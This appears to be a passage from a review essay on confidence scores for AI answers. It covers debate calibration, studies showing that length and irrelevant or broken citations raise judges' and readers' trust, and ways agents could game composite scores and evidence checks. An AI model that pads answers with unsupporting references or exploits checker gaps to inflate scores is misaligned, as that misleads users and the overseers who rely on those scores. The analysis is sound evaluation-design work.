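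Zhu and colleagues trained agents to state a calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the others' confidence when revising their answers. They also started debates with more varied answers. Their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. They say earlier attempts to correct confidence scores after training brought limited gains. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) likewise reports that Chen and colleagues (2024) found corrected weights only slightly better than raw weights or a plain vote.

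Agreement among agents is not a safe substitute for confidence either. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that the same share of votes can be strong or weak evidence that an answer is correct. Agents that communicate may settle on the same wrong answer, which makes their agreement look like better evidence than it is. When agents answer independently, their wrong answers are scattered, so even a modest share of the votes can be good evidence.

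### Rewarding the features

A feature that predicts correctness may stop doing so once someone tries to produce it deliberately. Schools have had this problem with automated essay scoring, which grades essays partly on measurable features, such as length and vocabulary, that often go with good writing. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program called BABEL, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. Commercial scoring software gave these essays high marks. Long words usually accompany good arguments when students write in good faith, but BABEL generated them without the arguments.

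The same thing can happen without the agent intending to exploit the score. Suppose 30% of its drafts have at least three references, whether or not they are right. If a program takes eight independent drafts and sends the one with the most references, 94% of the answers it sends will have at least three, but accuracy will be the same as before. Sending low-scoring answers back to the agent until they pass has a similar effect.

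Training can apply much stronger pressure. Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If the judge favours long answers, the model learns to write them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tested four open models as judges on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Two, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers, while people showed no significant preference. An instruction meant to counter the length bias left at least 97% of the judges' decisions unchanged. A third judge, Skywork, which was trained specifically to rate answers, showed almost no preference for length.

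Answer length also influences people's judgments in other settings. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, estimated the effect of length on its users' votes at 0.141, where 0 would mean no effect. It cites values of 0.25 to 0.33 from three sites that cover more general questions.

*Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on answers from search systems. References that supported an answer's claims raised its chance of winning, with an estimated effect of 0.29, but irrelevant references had almost the same effect (0.27). *OmniScientist* (2025) also found that answers with many citations beat more selective ones, even when they discussed each source only briefly. A model trained on such votes would learn to add references whether or not they supported its claims.

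*SciArena*, by contrast, found that its users preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues reanalysed SciArena votes, controlling for length, content and which models had written the answers, and found that people preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations overall. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. SciArena's voters are researchers who could open the sources, which probably explains part of the difference.

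None of these studies trained an agent to raise a composite confidence score. They show that common forms of training and selection can reward length and references for their own sake, but not how much this would inflate scores from a formula such as S.

### Readers' trust

Experiments suggest that readers often don't correct for padding in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In the main comparison of length, each person saw explanations of different lengths on different questions. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words, giving only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

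Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the short phrase, and the difference could be due to chance. Most knew little about the subjects, and experts might do better.

People were less confident after reading "I am not sure" than after "I am sure", whatever the length. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches the wording to the model's internal probability, by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. This improved both calibration and discrimination in people's judgments, although their own answers were no more accurate. The benefit depends on the probability being informative. If a developer based the same phrases on an untested score, readers would probably follow them just as closely.

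The style of an explanation may matter less. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that style substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Adding reference links to AI-written search results increased trust, even when the links were broken or invented, and these raised trust as much as valid ones. Highlighting how confident the AI was in parts of an answer lowered trust, whether the confidence was high or low. Showing a confidence score therefore won't necessarily make people rely on an answer more.

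Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even randomly chosen links raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Participants checked a link in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, and moving the mouse over a link to see its address counted as a check. A formula that counts references therefore raises the score for something most readers also accept without checking.

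### Checks on evidence

Defenders of composite scores can reasonably answer these objections by replacing features that an agent can add without improving its answer with evidence checks that run outside the model. An agent can add a third reference to any answer, but it can't make a quotation appear in a document it doesn't control or make a failing program pass tests it can't edit. A model that learns to satisfy such a check may also improve its answers. For example, when Rao and colleagues gave models a link checker, the models replaced nearly all their dead links.

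The agent then has an incentive to exploit whatever the check leaves out. BITEM's agent had to support its claims with real quotations, but it could still raise its confidence score with true claims that didn't establish the answer. Checking only for support also rewards an agent for saying little, and the best-supported system in the TREC evaluation said little. A designer who rewards support should also check whether the answer covers the question. An entailment check also relies on a model that makes mistakes, which an agent trained against it could learn to exploit.

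A developer can check for this by labelling two random samples of high-scoring answers as right or wrong, one from before the score becomes a target and one from after. If 85% of answers above the cut-off were right before and 70% are right after, samples of about 120 answers each would detect the drop four times out of five. The developer couldn't detect it from the scores alone, because every answer in both samples would be above the cut-off.
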